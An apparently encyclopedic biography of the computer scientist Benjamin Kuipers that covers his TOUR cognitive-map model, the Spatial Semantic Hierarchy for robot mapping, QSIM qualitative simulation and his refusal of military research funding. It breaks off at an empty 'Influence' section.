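# Benjamin Kuipers: a career in artificial intelligence from MIT to Texas and Michigan

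## Who is Benjamin Kuipers, and what posts has he held?

Benjamin Kuipers (born 7 April 1949) is an American computer scientist who has spent about fifty years in artificial intelligence studying how a machine can hold and use commonsense knowledge. He worked first on knowledge of space, then of physical change, and late in his career on ethics, which he treats as another domain of common sense. He has refused military research funding for nearly all of that time.

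Commonsense knowledge is what people know without special training about space, objects, change and other people. They can use it even when their information is incomplete. For example, someone who passes a church on the left while walking to a new bakery knows that it will be on the right on the way home. Such knowledge is hard to give to a computer because nobody thinks to write it down. In *A Focus on Trust*, a profile for Swarthmore College's magazine, Mackenzie described the task as teaching a computer things so obvious that people do not know how they know them.

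Much of Kuipers's technical work was a search for ways to represent knowledge that suit the incomplete information people have. Knowledge representation is the way a program stores information so that it can draw conclusions from it, and the form of storage affects which conclusions are easy to draw. For example, a program that stores the way to a bakery as a list of turns can reproduce that route but can't find a short cut. It could find one if it stored exact coordinates instead, but a person on foot rarely has those measurements.

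### From pure mathematics to the MIT AI Lab

Kuipers comes from Grand Rapids, Michigan, and finished high school in Ann Arbor in 1966, according to *Benjamin Kuipers*, a University of Michigan biography signed with his initials. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics with high honours from Swarthmore College in 1970. He then worked for two years in Harvard's psychology department, doing alternate service as a conscientious objector.

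Kuipers entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study pure mathematics. He recalled in *An Intellectual History of the Spatial Semantic Hierarchy* that he fully intended to avoid practical applications. He had always liked the idea of a science of the mind, but a college psychology course had badly disappointed him: "The interesting parts weren't scientific, and the scientific parts weren't interesting." In the spring of 1973, on a whim, he took the graduate introduction to artificial intelligence that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert taught at MIT, and he was hooked at once.

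Kuipers was attracted to symbolic computation, in which a program works on symbols that stand for things and their relations. He thought this mathematics could rigorously model the interesting parts of the mind, so he did not see himself as giving up mathematics for engineering. Some fifty years later he gave Mackenzie a similar account, saying he had wanted to know whether the mind could be understood mathematically and felt that AI was creating the mathematics to do it.

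Kuipers spent the summer of 1973 reading papers at the MIT AI Lab. Minsky's classes introduced him to Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children develop their knowledge of space, time and causality. Minsky and the writings of the AI pioneer John McCarthy also convinced him that commonsense knowledge was a bottleneck for the whole field. He decided to work on it but did not yet know how to begin.

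### Frames, and where the slots come from

That summer Minsky was circulating drafts of a memo that became famous, *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974). In it he complained that most theories in AI and psychology worked with pieces "too minute, local, and unstructured" to explain why common-sense thought is so effective. He proposed a larger unit called the frame, a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party.

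A frame for a birthday party might have slots for the host, the guests, the food and the presents. Each slot can hold a value, and many start with a default that stands until better information replaces it, so a program can assume there will be cake before it has any information about the particular party. A programmer can also attach procedures to a slot that work out its missing value from the other slots. If the program is told only that Ann went shopping on the way to Tom's party, it can use the empty slot for presents to infer that she was probably buying one.

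Minsky contrasted frames with formal logic, in which a program holds many separate propositions and derives new ones from them by rules of inference. Kuipers notes that researchers now understand well how frames are equivalent to first-order predicate logic, the standard logic of objects and their relations. He and Jimi Crawford later built a formal logic around his own version of frames. If the two are equivalent, the advantage of frames lies in how a program organises and finds its knowledge, not in what it can express.

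Kuipers found the idea compelling, but he remembers telling Patrick Winston, another AI researcher at MIT, that he wondered where the slots come from. The birthday-party frame explains how a program might use the knowledge that parties involve presents, but not how anyone discovers that presents deserve a slot and the colour of the curtains does not. The programmer decides this for a computer program, which is a rather unsatisfying answer because children have no programmer. Piaget's work suggested that children develop even their basic grasp of space and time in stages.

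Kuipers faced the same difficulty in his own work. His dissertation presented the TOUR model, a computer model of how a traveller builds up a mental map, and he designed the slots in its frames himself. His later mapping robots learned the layout of a building, but they relied on a designer's knowledge of which sensor readings were useful and how the motors would change them. In 1984 Ron Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed a problem in which an agent must learn without even this help. The agent starts in an unknown world with sensor and motor signals, but without information about how either relates to its surroundings, and has to learn to predict what its actions will do.

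Around 1988 Kuipers and David Pierce, one of his doctoral students at Texas, began work on a version of this problem in which sensing and movement are continuous. Their learning agent sorted its signals into distinct senses, then found out which actions changed them reliably. Kuipers acknowledges that the work had assumptions and limitations. It partly answers the question he put to Winston, but only at the lowest level, where an agent learns what its own body can sense and do, which is far short of understanding something like a birthday party.

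### Xerox PARC and the choice of a thesis

Kuipers's first AI research was about vision. At Minsky's suggestion, he wrote a paper on how a program could tell apart a small set of block-shaped objects. The program guessed which object it was looking at and checked the guess by following the edges from corner to corner. When the evidence contradicted the guess, it switched to another. The paper won him an invitation to spend the summer of 1974 with Danny Bobrow and Terry Winograd at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto. He got the recognition program running there on the Alto, PARC's pioneering personal computer, "alternately marveling at the wonderful new technology and taking it totally for granted."

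As the summer ended, Kuipers told Bobrow that he had enjoyed the vision work but really wanted to study commonsense knowledge, and asked for advice because he did not know where to start. Bobrow suggested that he look at a project on a simulated robot learning the structure of a simulated city, by Joe Becker and Bill Merriam at BBN, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Kuipers writes that he knew immediately this was the right problem, for two reasons. Knowledge of space is arguably the foundation for most other kinds of commonsense knowledge, though plenty of people might dispute that. The problem also seemed to divide into parts small enough to solve and later combine, which is important for a doctoral student's project. He finished the dissertation within three years.

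MIT awarded Kuipers a doctorate in mathematics in 1977, although he had spent most of his time at the AI Lab. His adviser was Minsky, whom he described to Mackenzie as "the ultimate hands-off advisor". *Benjamin Jack Kuipers*, his entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's online database of doctoral advisers, lists Papert as a second adviser.

### Posts from 1977 to 2024

The official record of his career is the University of Michigan's *Report of Faculty Retirement*, a one-page memoir. The Regents, the university's governing board, approved it on 16 May 2024. It agrees with his own biography on nearly every date. The biography gives more detail on his early years, but only the memoir covers his retirement.

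Kuipers stayed at MIT in 1977–78 as a postdoctoral research associate in the Division for Study and Research in Education. He worked with Albert Stevens, a psychologist at BBN, on a grant from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. From 1978 to 1984 he was an assistant professor of mathematics at Tufts University, near Boston. During these years he set aside spatial knowledge to study how people reason about physical change, starting with how doctors think about the kidney.

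He spent 1984–85 back at MIT, in its Laboratory for Computer Science. The Regents' memoir omits this year and goes straight from Tufts to Texas. The year was eventful, since Rivest, at MIT in 1984, posed his problem about the agent in an unknown world.

In 1985 Kuipers joined the University of Texas at Austin as an associate professor of computer science, his first faculty post outside a mathematics department. He became a full professor in 1992 and chaired the department from 1997 to 2001. He stayed at Texas for more than twenty-three years, his longest appointment, and most of his doctoral students took their degrees there. In 1986 he published QSIM, his method for predicting how a physical system might behave from facts such as whether a quantity is rising or falling.

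Kuipers moved to the University of Michigan in January 2009 as professor of computer science and engineering, returning to the city where he had gone to high school. At Michigan he helped found what is now the Robotics Department and turned to the ethics of AI. He retired on 31 May 2024, at seventy-five, and the Regents named him professor emeritus of electrical engineering and computer science. By then, according to the university, he had written more than 200 technical papers.

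### Fellowships

Kuipers is a fellow of three learned societies. The first to elect him was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. AAAI reserves the title for people who have made significant and sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Members nominate candidates, and a committee of nine existing fellows chooses among them. It elected Kuipers in 1992, in a group of about twenty, for "fundamental contributions to qualitative reasoning about physical systems (QSIM)" and for qualitative methods of robot exploration and cognitive mapping. Kenneth Forbus, another leading figure in qualitative reasoning, became a fellow the same year.

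The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made Kuipers a fellow in 1999 for contributions to qualitative reasoning and representation. Fellow is its highest grade of membership, and the institute promotes fewer than 0.1% of its voting members to that grade each year, according to *Congratulations to the IEEE Fellows Class of 2023*, a notice from its robotics society, IEEE RAS.

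The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, elected him a fellow in 2012. Its fellowship honours efforts to advance science or its applications that the society judges scientifically or socially distinguished, and its council votes on the final list. Of the 702 new fellows that year, 19 were at Michigan, the most at any American institution. The University of Michigan's *U-M leads nation with 19 AAAS fellows* (2012) gives the reason for each. Kuipers was chosen for his work on how to represent "incomplete knowledge" about space and changing physical systems, and how to put it to good use. That describes his first thirty-five years of research well. None of the three citations mentions ethics, for which he became known later.

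### Where the records disagree

The sources give three different counts of his doctoral students. The Regents put the number at 35. Mackenzie, writing about a year and a half later, counted 32 at Texas and five at Michigan, which makes 37. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists 27, with 23 at Texas and four at Michigan.

The lowest figure is the easiest to explain, because the database relies on submissions and invites additions. The gap between 35 and 37 could come from students with two supervisors, or from students who finished after the university wrote its memoir, but neither source lists names. The Regents' figure is more authoritative as a formal record, and "at least 35" is a safe wording.

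Several biographies are also out of date about his position. The one on the University of Michigan's website describes him as a serving professor. Kuipers evidently wrote it around 2008 or 2009, since it lists a 2008 essay as forthcoming. The University of Texas at Austin's departmental profile, *Benjamin Kuipers*, is headed "Professor Emeritus", but its text describes him as a professor at Michigan who formerly held an endowed chair at Texas. The heading may refer to a Texas title, which would make him emeritus at both universities. The memoir of May 2024 is the most reliable source for his present status.

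## What did his 1977 dissertation show, and what grew out of it?

In *Representing Knowledge of Large-Scale Space*, Kuipers (1977) tried to explain how people learn their way around a city when they can see only one street corner at a time. He built the TOUR model, a program that read simple route directions and built up partial knowledge of Cambridge, Massachusetts. It showed that many small inferences, each requiring little computation, can add up to usable knowledge of a city, even when the information arrives in fragments. Kuipers left the question of whether people make the same inferences to later experiments.

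Kuipers defines a large-scale space as one that a person can't perceive all at once, so a traveller has to work out its structure from observations made over time. Physical size doesn't matter, since a city can be a small-scale space when seen from an airplane, and a drawing becomes a large-scale one when viewed through a small movable hole. The cognitive map is a person's knowledge of such a space's structure. It includes which streets meet and the order of places along them, but not what the streets or places look like.

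### Sketch maps of Boston

Before building the model, Kuipers collected route directions, descriptions of cities and sketch maps from anyone available. *Modeling Spatial Knowledge* (Kuipers, 1978), the journal version of the dissertation, reports about fifty interviews, all with adults. The interviews were uncontrolled, and Kuipers later called them "informal probes", meant to give him a close sense of the phenomenon.

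People were poor at judging distances and directions, but they usually knew which streets met and in what order places came along a street. Many drew a map by following a route in their minds, and they could miss a wrong angle until the route returned to its start and the same place appeared at two distant spots on the paper. Even then, they could find it hard to tell which line was wrong. Boston suited this research because its street patterns are often regular within one area but don't continue into the next.

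The urban planner Kevin Lynch had reported much the same in *The Image of the City* (1960), after interviewing residents of three cities. That makes the pattern more credible than it would be from fifty informal interviews alone. The fifty interviews aren't a test of the TOUR model, though, because Kuipers drew on them to design it.

### Neither a map nor a network

People often know two districts well without knowing how one lies in relation to the other. Kuipers thought this everyday experience easily refuted the obvious theory that people carry a map in the head and inspect it as they would a printed one. A printed map has a single frame of reference, so its reader can compare any two positions on it.

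Another theory is that people remember a street network, a set of points joined by lines. This fits the finding that they remember connections best, and Kuipers considered it a good but incomplete theory. A network alone can't support a sense of direction. Someone could know every turn between home and the station without being able to point towards the station. The routes people find hard also differ from those that are hard for a standard network-search algorithm.

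Kuipers therefore combined the two ideas. He took the network as the foundation and attached many small maps to parts of it, each with its own frame of reference.

### Inside the TOUR model

The program keeps a frame, in Minsky's sense, for each place, path and region in the map. The frame for a place lists the paths through it and the angles at which they leave. The frame for a path lists its places in order, but the order can be incomplete. For example, the program can store that Broadway's crossings with Inman Street and Prospect Street both lie between Harvard Square and Kendall Square, without storing which comes first. A program that accepted only complete sequences would have to store an arbitrary order or discard the information. Kuipers thought common sense can cope with poor information because it can store incomplete knowledge in this way.

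The model takes the traveller's movements as input, in the form of two kinds of action. GO-TO moves the traveller from one place to another along a single path, and TURN changes the path or direction at a place. A small working memory, the "You Are Here" pointer, holds the current place, the current path and the direction of travel. The direction is +1 if the traveller is passing the places on that path in their stored order, and −1 if in reverse.

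Every action has slots for the positions before and after it, and most of these slots are blank when an instruction arrives. Simple rules fill in the blanks using the pointer and the map, copy anything new into the map, and move the pointer forward.

The rules never search the whole map. Apart from a few bounded searches, they can use only the current instruction, the one before it, the pointer, and the frames these refer to directly. A step therefore takes no longer in a large map than in a small one. This restriction also means that the program can miss conclusions that follow from the information it has, and that it often has to go over the same route several times.

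### A walk to Putnam Circle

Kuipers demonstrated the rules on a short route in Cambridge. The traveller stands on Prospect Street where it crosses Broadway and gets three directions: take Prospect Street to Central Square, turn right, and take Mass Ave to Putnam Circle. The map already has Harvard Square, Central Square and MIT in that order along Mass Ave, but it has no link between Prospect Street and Central Square and nothing about Putnam Circle.

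The first direction names a street and a destination but no starting point, so a rule copies the starting point from the pointer. The program stores that Central Square is on Prospect Street, and that the street runs from the Broadway crossing to Central Square. This puts the two places in order along the street, so the pointer can place the traveller at Central Square, facing in the +1 direction on Prospect Street.

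"Turn right" supplies only an angle of 90 degrees, and the pointer again supplies the start. The map shows two streets at Central Square, and the traveller is leaving one of them, so the program applies a rule and assumes that the turn leads onto the other, Mass Ave. But the map has no angle for Prospect Street at Central Square, so the program can't work out whether a right turn leads towards Harvard Square or MIT, and it leaves the direction blank.

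For the third direction, the program creates a frame for Putnam Circle and records that it is on Mass Ave. It can't tell where along the street Putnam Circle is, because the direction of travel is still blank. The pointer moves to Putnam Circle anyway, just as a visitor can follow directions without understanding the geography.

The program also saves the whole route, which records something the map doesn't, that a right turn from Prospect Street at Central Square leads towards Putnam Circle. If the traveller later makes the same right turn on the way to Harvard Square, a rule can fill in the direction of the turn, because the map has Harvard Square's position on Mass Ave. A second pass over the new route adds the missing angle to the frame for Central Square. If the program then goes over the first route again, it can place Putnam Circle on the Harvard side of Central Square, but it still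 can't determine whether Putnam Circle comes before or after Harvard Square.

### Headings, boundaries and regions

In a later chapter Kuipers repeated the route with headings, which the program measures in degrees within a local frame of reference. The traveller starts on Broadway, facing Kendall Square, and makes two right turns. The program counts each turn as exactly 90 degrees, so it gives Mass Ave the same heading as Broadway, as if the two streets were parallel. They can't be parallel, because Kuipers describes both as going through Harvard Square. He expected such errors, because a conclusion that is nearly right at one corner can be badly wrong across a district.

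Boundaries give less precise but more reliable knowledge. If the route to the public library turns left off Mass Ave and doesn't cross it again, the library is on the left side of Mass Ave, however much the route twists afterwards. Regions let the program plan on a larger scale. To get from Stanford to MIT, it can look up a route from Northern California to New England and then work out the short journeys at either end.

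### What the model left out

Kuipers's University of Michigan biography describes TOUR as the first comprehensive computational model of the human cognitive map. It modeled memory and inference comprehensively, but not perception. It took typed directions in which someone had already divided a continuous journey into places, paths and turns. Kuipers treated place recognition as a "black box" because it seemed as difficult as the general problem of vision.

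The program also had no way to trace or repair mistakes in its map. Kuipers argued that correct directions might leave its street network incomplete but would never make it wrong. One of his own rules weakens that claim, because the assumption that a right turn led onto Mass Ave could be false if Central Square had a third street missing from the map.

Kuipers also did not explain how people learn a hierarchy of regions, such as a town within a state, though the model could use one. He admitted that using exact numbers for distances and angles was unrealistic as a model of people.

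### Byun and the T-shaped corridor

Kuipers soon moved to other research but returned to spatial knowledge through work on robots. In 1986 Yung-Tai Byun, a new graduate student at Texas, wanted to work on robot exploration. TOUR had assumed that experience was already divided into places, but a robot receives a continuous stream of sensor readings, with nothing to mark where one place ends and the next begins.

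The two men considered the simplest interesting layout they could think of, two corridors that meet in a T. A map of it has four places: the three dead ends and the junction. They proposed to define these places by how the robot behaves under control laws, the rules that turn sensor readings into motor commands. One control law keeps the robot in the middle of a corridor. Near the junction, another takes over and uses hill-climbing, in which the robot takes small steps that make its distances to the nearest obstacles more equal, until no step helps. The robot ends at the same spot wherever in the neighbourhood it starts, so that spot can serve as a place in the map.

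They first called such a spot a distinctive place. They later realised that the robot settles into a direction as well as a position, and began to speak of distinctive states. The junction of the T is one place with four distinctive states, because a robot lined up with the walls can face any of the three corridors or the blank wall. Turning moves the robot from one state to another.

This method stops errors from accumulating. A robot that tracks its position by adding up its movements also adds up the errors in them, so a small error in each corridor can leave it badly lost after twenty. Byun's robot also drifts, but hill-climbing brings it to the same point at each junction, so it starts the next corridor without the earlier error. The method fails only if the robot drifts so far that it misses the neighbourhood of the junction.

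*A robust qualitative method for spatial learning in unknown environments* (Kuipers and Byun, 1988) presented the approach at AAAI's national conference. *A Robot Exploration and Mapping Strategy Based on a Semantic Hierarchy* (Kuipers and Byun, 1991) reported detailed tests on NX, a simulated robot with sixteen distance sensors and a compass. NX built the correct map with random sensor errors of zero, five and ten per cent. When a place resembled one it had already visited, NX followed a known path from there to check whether it led to the expected neighbour.

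These conditions were favourable because the compass made it easier to match directions and nothing else in the simulated buildings moved. The robot also checked only one path away, so it could make mistakes in a sufficiently uniform building.

AAAI's *Awards* (2007) lists the 1988 paper as the honourable mention for the Classic Paper award, which recognised the most influential paper from the 1988 conference. The winner was a paper on Bayesian classification by Peter Cheeseman and colleagues. Kuipers's biography calls his paper one of the two most influential. This is fair, but it omits that the other paper won.

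### The Spatial Semantic Hierarchy

Kuipers (2000), in *The Spatial Semantic Hierarchy*, combined TOUR and the robot work in a single theory of how people and robots know large-scale space. The Spatial Semantic Hierarchy (SSH) has four levels:

- The control level contains the control laws that take a traveller along a path and into a distinctive state.
- The causal level leaves out the details of movement and records what the traveller sees, what it does, and what it sees next.
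- The topological level accounts for those experiences with places, paths and regions, as in TOUR.
- The metrical level merges local distances and angles into one map with a single frame of reference. Kuipers considered such a map useful but seldom essential.

A traveller can know different parts of a city at different levels. For example, some people can drive a route but can't describe it at home. Kuipers explained this as incomplete causal knowledge. Each view along the way prompts the right action, but the driver doesn't remember which view comes next and has to be on the route to see it.

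The SSH also partly solved the problem of wrong maps. Emilio Remolina, another doctoral student, formalised the theory in logic, which led to an algorithm that retains every map that is consistent with the robot's experience so far. When the robot reaches a place that looks familiar, the algorithm creates one map in which the robot has returned to the old place and another in which it has found a new place that looks the same. It discards maps that later observations contradict. If the theory's assumptions hold, the correct map is always among those that remain, so the robot never has to find and undo a mistake. In his history of the work, Kuipers reports no similar progress on how people learn a hierarchy of regions.

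### Exact local maps, and an agent without a designer

By the early 2000s other roboticists were having great success with simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds an exact map directly from its sensor readings while working out its own position on that map. Large loops are difficult for this method because small errors add up, and the end of the loop fails to meet its start. The people who drew sketch maps for Kuipers had trouble with large loops for much the same reason.

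In 2004 Kuipers and his students introduced a hybrid SSH, which uses SLAM only for the space a robot can sense from where it is. The robot no longer has to drive to the exact middle of a junction, because it can find its position on the local map. The network of places still represents larger spaces. The robot first works out which places are the same, then uses the network as a skeleton for joining the local maps. The team used this method to build an accurate overall map of an office environment with several large nested loops.

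Kuipers and David Pierce built a learning agent that started without a designer's knowledge of its sensors and motors and reached the starting point of the SSH. It wandered at random while it worked out how its sensors were arranged, and identified its basic movements from how readings shifted across that arrangement. It could then build its own control laws for hill-climbing and following paths, and use them to reach distinctive states.

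Kuipers and Patrick Beeson later used mapping to improve perception. Their agent first sorted its views so crudely that different places could look the same. It explored until it found the correct map, then used that map to learn which detailed views belonged to which place. In two experiments in real environments, it quickly reached 100 per cent accuracy in recognising places.

### Robot mapping now

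Metrical maps have dominated robot navigation, according to *osmAG-Nav* (2026), a paper on indoor navigation. The most common kind is the occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small squares and marks each as free or blocked. Many researchers now add layers to such maps. In a 3D scene graph, for example, objects belong to rooms, rooms to floors and floors to a building. The survey *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI* (2025) cites evidence that these layered maps scale better than flat ones in large environments. *osmAG-Nav* credits the SSH with formalising the idea of layered spatial knowledge.

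Networks of places are attractive partly because they save memory. *A Survey of Spatial Memory Representations for Efficient Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that they grow with the number of distinct places, not with the volume of space. It also cautions that the 48 megabytes needed by Hydra, a system that builds scene graphs as a robot moves, cover only the graph and exclude the detailed metrical model underneath.

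Kuipers's layers have therefore lasted better than the order in which he proposed to build them. He and Byun wanted a robot to build the network first and add geometry later, whereas Hydra's graph rests on a geometric model from the start. The hybrid SSH is closer to current practice because it uses a network to join exact local maps. Maps that have to be accurate across a whole environment are still prone to accumulating errors, the problem he and Byun set out to avoid, according to *OpenNavMap* (2026), a paper on visual navigation.

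## Why did he refuse military funding, and what did he work on instead?

Kuipers refused military funding because he did not want his life's work to contribute to war. He decided this around 1978, when he found that the agencies most interested in his research on the cognitive map wanted it for cruise missiles. He studied how physicians reason about the kidney instead, which led to QSIM.

### From the draft board to DARPA

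As a student during the Vietnam War, Kuipers applied for conscientious objector status, which allowed a man who objected to war on moral grounds to do civilian work instead of military service. He then realised that he had no plan if the draft board refused. He told Mackenzie that he was prepared to go to prison rather than leave for Canada. The board granted his application.

His objection did not yet extend to military research money. The Defense Department paid for part of the work at the MIT AI Lab, where he wrote his dissertation, and DARPA paid for his postdoctoral year. During that year he discovered that others wanted his research for cruise missiles. A cruise missile has to find its own way over a long distance, and Kuipers was studying how a traveller does that with incomplete knowledge.

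According to his University of Michigan biography, interest in the work came mainly from military agencies. He went further in *Make Robots Not War*, a Village Voice article from about 2003, recalling that the only interested agency "wanted to build smart cruise missiles". He resolved never to take military money again.

Kuipers may have had reasons besides funding for changing subject. In his history of the spatial research, he writes that he changed direction "for a variety of reasons", though the only source he cites for them is his essay on military funding.

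### A public testimony

In that essay, *Why don't I take military funding?*, which he dates to 2003, Kuipers presents his refusal as public testimony that a computer scientist can have a successful research career without military money. According to his University of Michigan biography, he doesn't condemn the researchers who accept it or the agencies that provide it. Kuipers had joined the Quakers in 1975, and "testimony" is also their word for a belief that people express through their conduct.

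Kuipers's career shows that a researcher can succeed without military funding, but not how many others could do the same. Steven Aftergood, a policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Village Voice that in many fields there was no alternative to Defense Department money. Two Nobel laureates, the physicist Steven Weinberg and the biologist Richard Roberts, couldn't name a colleague who was refusing it. The newspaper found two other researchers who refused it, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh at Carnegie Mellon and the neuroscientist Steve Potter in Atlanta.

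Because he refused military funding, Kuipers had to set aside the subject of his dissertation at the start of his career, when most researchers are trying to build on theirs. He was lucky, or perceptive, to find another subject that suited him so well.

### Should a researcher refuse harmless projects too?

Military agencies also pay for research that seems harmless or even helps to prevent violence. In *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, the science journalist John Horgan gives the example of a 1968 DARPA grant to Gene Sharp, a political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance. Sharp's books reportedly inspired movements that brought down governments in Serbia, Tunisia and Egypt. Kuipers would have to refuse a grant like Sharp's under his rule against military funding.

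Kuipers accepts that military agencies support a lot of "valuable and virtuous" research. But he told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that a testimony "has to be clear and visible to be useful". If he took some military grants and refused others, people would have to study each project to understand his position.

He also thinks that a harmless project can change over time. He described to The Village Voice a slippery slope that he had seen in the careers of several colleagues:

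- A researcher starts on a project that is completely fine.
- When the grant comes up for renewal, students depend on it for support. The agency will fund the same research, but wants the proposal to use a military example.
- At the next renewal there is less money for pure research, so the laboratory takes on some military applications.
- Later the researcher has to visit commanders and convince them that the work will help in the field.

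Kuipers said that after a decade or two, a researcher who takes military funding has become a different person and finds their younger self naive. This is a good argument for deciding in advance whether to take it, because each step is small and refusing becomes harder once students rely on the money. But he based this on what he saw among colleagues and did not estimate how often it happens.

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder (2024) examined the Defense Department's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, concentrating on those for AI researchers. He argues that even calls for "basic research", which supposedly has no particular application, enlist academics in a war-fighting agenda. If so, the first step on the slope Kuipers describes is less innocent than he makes it sound. But the calls are better evidence of what the department wants than of what researchers end up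 doing.

Some researchers decide case by case which military funding to accept. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2016), in *Why I took military funding*, recalls taking a job in England partly to avoid seeking money for battlefield robotics. Bryson later accepted military funding for research on cultural variation. Bryson argues that American planners had made mistakes that led to many Afghan and Iraqi deaths, and that a better understanding of culture might have prevented some of them. In at least this case, accepting some military funding did not obviously lead to work on weapons.

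Bryson also points out that refusing the money doesn't control how anyone uses the results. She had put all her code online, so she might already have been affecting who got bombed. Missile designers can likewise read Kuipers's published mapping methods for free. His refusal keeps the military from directing his research but not from using it in weapons. This weakens his original reason for refusing more than it weakens the testimony, which is only about whether a career without military funding is possible.

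### The argument from national defence

Many people also believe that a country needs armed forces and that scientists should help equip them. The Village Voice asked whether guided missiles had reduced civilian casualties compared with earlier bombing campaigns. It also quoted a Navy research officer who cited artificial blood and chemical-attack detectors as examples of purely defensive work. Bryson argues more generally that peace depends on ensuring that an attacker would lose more than it expects to gain.

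The newspaper describes Kuipers as an avowed pacifist, so he presumably disagrees with much of this. But he doesn't say in his testimony that anyone else must become a pacifist. A country could need a defence laboratory and still have room for computer scientists who choose not to work for one. The argument from defence would be a stronger objection if he called on every scientist to refuse.

### Who paid instead

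The acknowledgements in his papers show who funded his work. Kuipers (1986) credits the National Library of Medicine, part of the US National Institutes of Health, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American computer science. His 2000 paper on the Spatial Semantic Hierarchy lists two grants from the NSF, one from NASA and two from the Texas Advanced Research Program, a state scheme.

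By 2000, civilian agencies were funding research on the cognitive map. In the 1970s he had found only military interest in the subject. His refusal of military funding delayed his research on it, but he returned to it with Byun in 1986, although he says it stayed a secondary concern until the mid-1990s.

NASA is a civilian agency, but it isn't completely separate from the military. The Village Voice notes that the space shuttle flew secret military missions. Kuipers's rule concerns who provides the money, which is much easier to check than every connection a funder might have.

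### How physicians reason about the kidney

In the late 1970s Kuipers began working with Jerome Kassirer, an expert on kidney disease and medical decision-making. They recorded experienced physicians reasoning aloud about kidney disorders and studied the transcripts word by word, a method called protocol analysis.

The transcripts, which Kuipers and Kassirer analysed in a 1984 paper, suggested that the physicians reasoned with qualitative values, thinking of blood pressure or the concentration of a salt as high or low, rising or falling. They connected these values through qualitative constraints, such as "when this pressure rises, that flow rises too". A physician can know this without knowing the equation for a particular patient's kidney. The TOUR model had stored the same sort of partial knowledge about streets.

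Kuipers now needed a way to work out what such a mechanism would do over time. Kuipers (1993) recalls that causal networks, which record what causes what, did not fit the problem well. Johan de Kleer's work on qualitative reasoning about physical systems fitted better, and Kuipers built on it. He added constraints for relationships whose exact form is unknown. He also added landmarks, which are important values of a quantity, such as the level at which a tank is full.

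*Commonsense Reasoning about Causality* (Kuipers, 1984) presented his first method for predicting behaviour from such constraints. QSIM, a much improved version, followed in 1986.

### A bathtub without numbers

A bathtub shows how QSIM works. Suppose that the tub starts empty, the tap runs at a constant rate and the drain is open. Nobody has measured the tap, the drain or the tub. The model has four constraints:

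- The inflow is constant and greater than zero.
- The outflow is zero when the tub is empty, and it increases whenever the amount of water increases.
- The net flow is the inflow minus the outflow.
- The amount of water changes at a rate equal to the net flow.

The amount of water, A, changes at the rate dA/dt = q − f(A), where q is the inflow and f(A) is the outflow. This is an ordinary differential equation. The function f could be any smooth function that starts at zero and always increases with A, so the model describes a family of equations. Kuipers calls such a model a qualitative differential equation.

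At the start there is no outflow, so the net flow equals the inflow and the water begins to rise. As it rises, the outflow increases and the net flow decreases, but the net flow is still greater than zero. QSIM now works out what can happen next. Two quantities are approaching landmarks: the amount of water is heading towards the rim, and the net flow is heading towards zero. Without any numbers, QSIM can't tell which will get there first, so it creates a branch for each possibility:

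- The net flow reaches zero while the water is below the rim. The inflow and outflow are now equal, so the level settles there.
- The net flow reaches zero just as the water reaches the rim. The level settles exactly at the rim.
- The water reaches the rim while the net flow is still above zero. The tub overflows.

The constraints also rule out some behaviors, such as the water rising to a peak and then falling back. For the water to fall, the net flow would have to drop below zero, passing through zero on the way. But when the net flow is zero, the water level stops changing, so the outflow stops changing too. Since the inflow is constant, the net flow then stays at zero.

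With numbers, we can tell which of the three branches occurs. Suppose the tap supplies 10 litres a minute and the drain removes a tenth of the water in the tub each minute. The flows balance at 100 litres, when the drain also removes 10 litres a minute. The water will settle below the rim of a 150-litre tub and exactly at the rim of a 100-litre tub, but it will overflow an 80-litre tub. In the first two tubs, the water gets ever closer to 100 litres without reaching it in finite time. QSIM can still describe this as settling because it treats infinity as a possible value of time, as Kuipers (1993) explains in his retrospective on the algorithm.

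### What QSIM guarantees

In *Qualitative simulation*, Kuipers (1986) proved what he later called the Guaranteed Coverage Theorem. If any ordinary differential equation fits the constraints, and its starting values fit the description of the initial state, then every solution matches some path through the tree of behaviours that QSIM predicts. So in the bathtub example, no combination of tap, drain and tub that fits the model can produce a fourth outcome.

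The basic idea of the proof is that at each step QSIM considers every change a smoothly varying quantity could make and discards only those that contradict a constraint. A real solution varies smoothly and satisfies all the constraints, so QSIM never discards it.

The theorem makes QSIM useful for checking safety. If no branch of the tree contains an overflow, an engineer knows without measuring anything that no system that fits the model can overflow. Large trees are hard to inspect by hand, so Kuipers and Benjamin Shults later used a program called a model checker to search them. It could check whether the tub overflows on any branch, or whether every branch ends with a steady level.

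### Behaviours that no real system shows

The tree is guaranteed to contain every real behaviour, but it may also contain spurious ones, which no system that fits the constraints could show. Kuipers (1985) had already proved in *Qualitative Simulation of Mechanisms* that any qualitative simulation algorithm will sometimes produce spurious behaviours, because it uses only local information about a behaviour.

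When a weight hangs on a spring without friction, the spring pulls it back harder the further it stretches, so the weight swings back and forth. The system conserves energy, so every swing is as wide as the last. But if the model's constraints relate only the position, speed and acceleration at each moment, none of them relates the width of one swing to the next, so the tree also has branches on which the swings grow or shrink.

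An engineer therefore can't treat a dangerous branch as proof of danger, because that branch may be spurious. Researchers developed filters to remove such branches, and some examine a complete behaviour instead of a single moment. For the spring, a filter could check that energy stays the same from one swing to the next. But in 2003 Cem Say and Levent Akın proved that no algorithm for models of QSIM's kind can always keep every real behaviour and remove every spurious one.

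Partial measurements can also shrink the tree, and Kuipers (1993) describes extensions of QSIM that use them. An engineer who knows only that the bathtub holds between 140 and 160 litres, and that the flows balance at between 90 and 110 litres, can rule out an overflow.

### Influence

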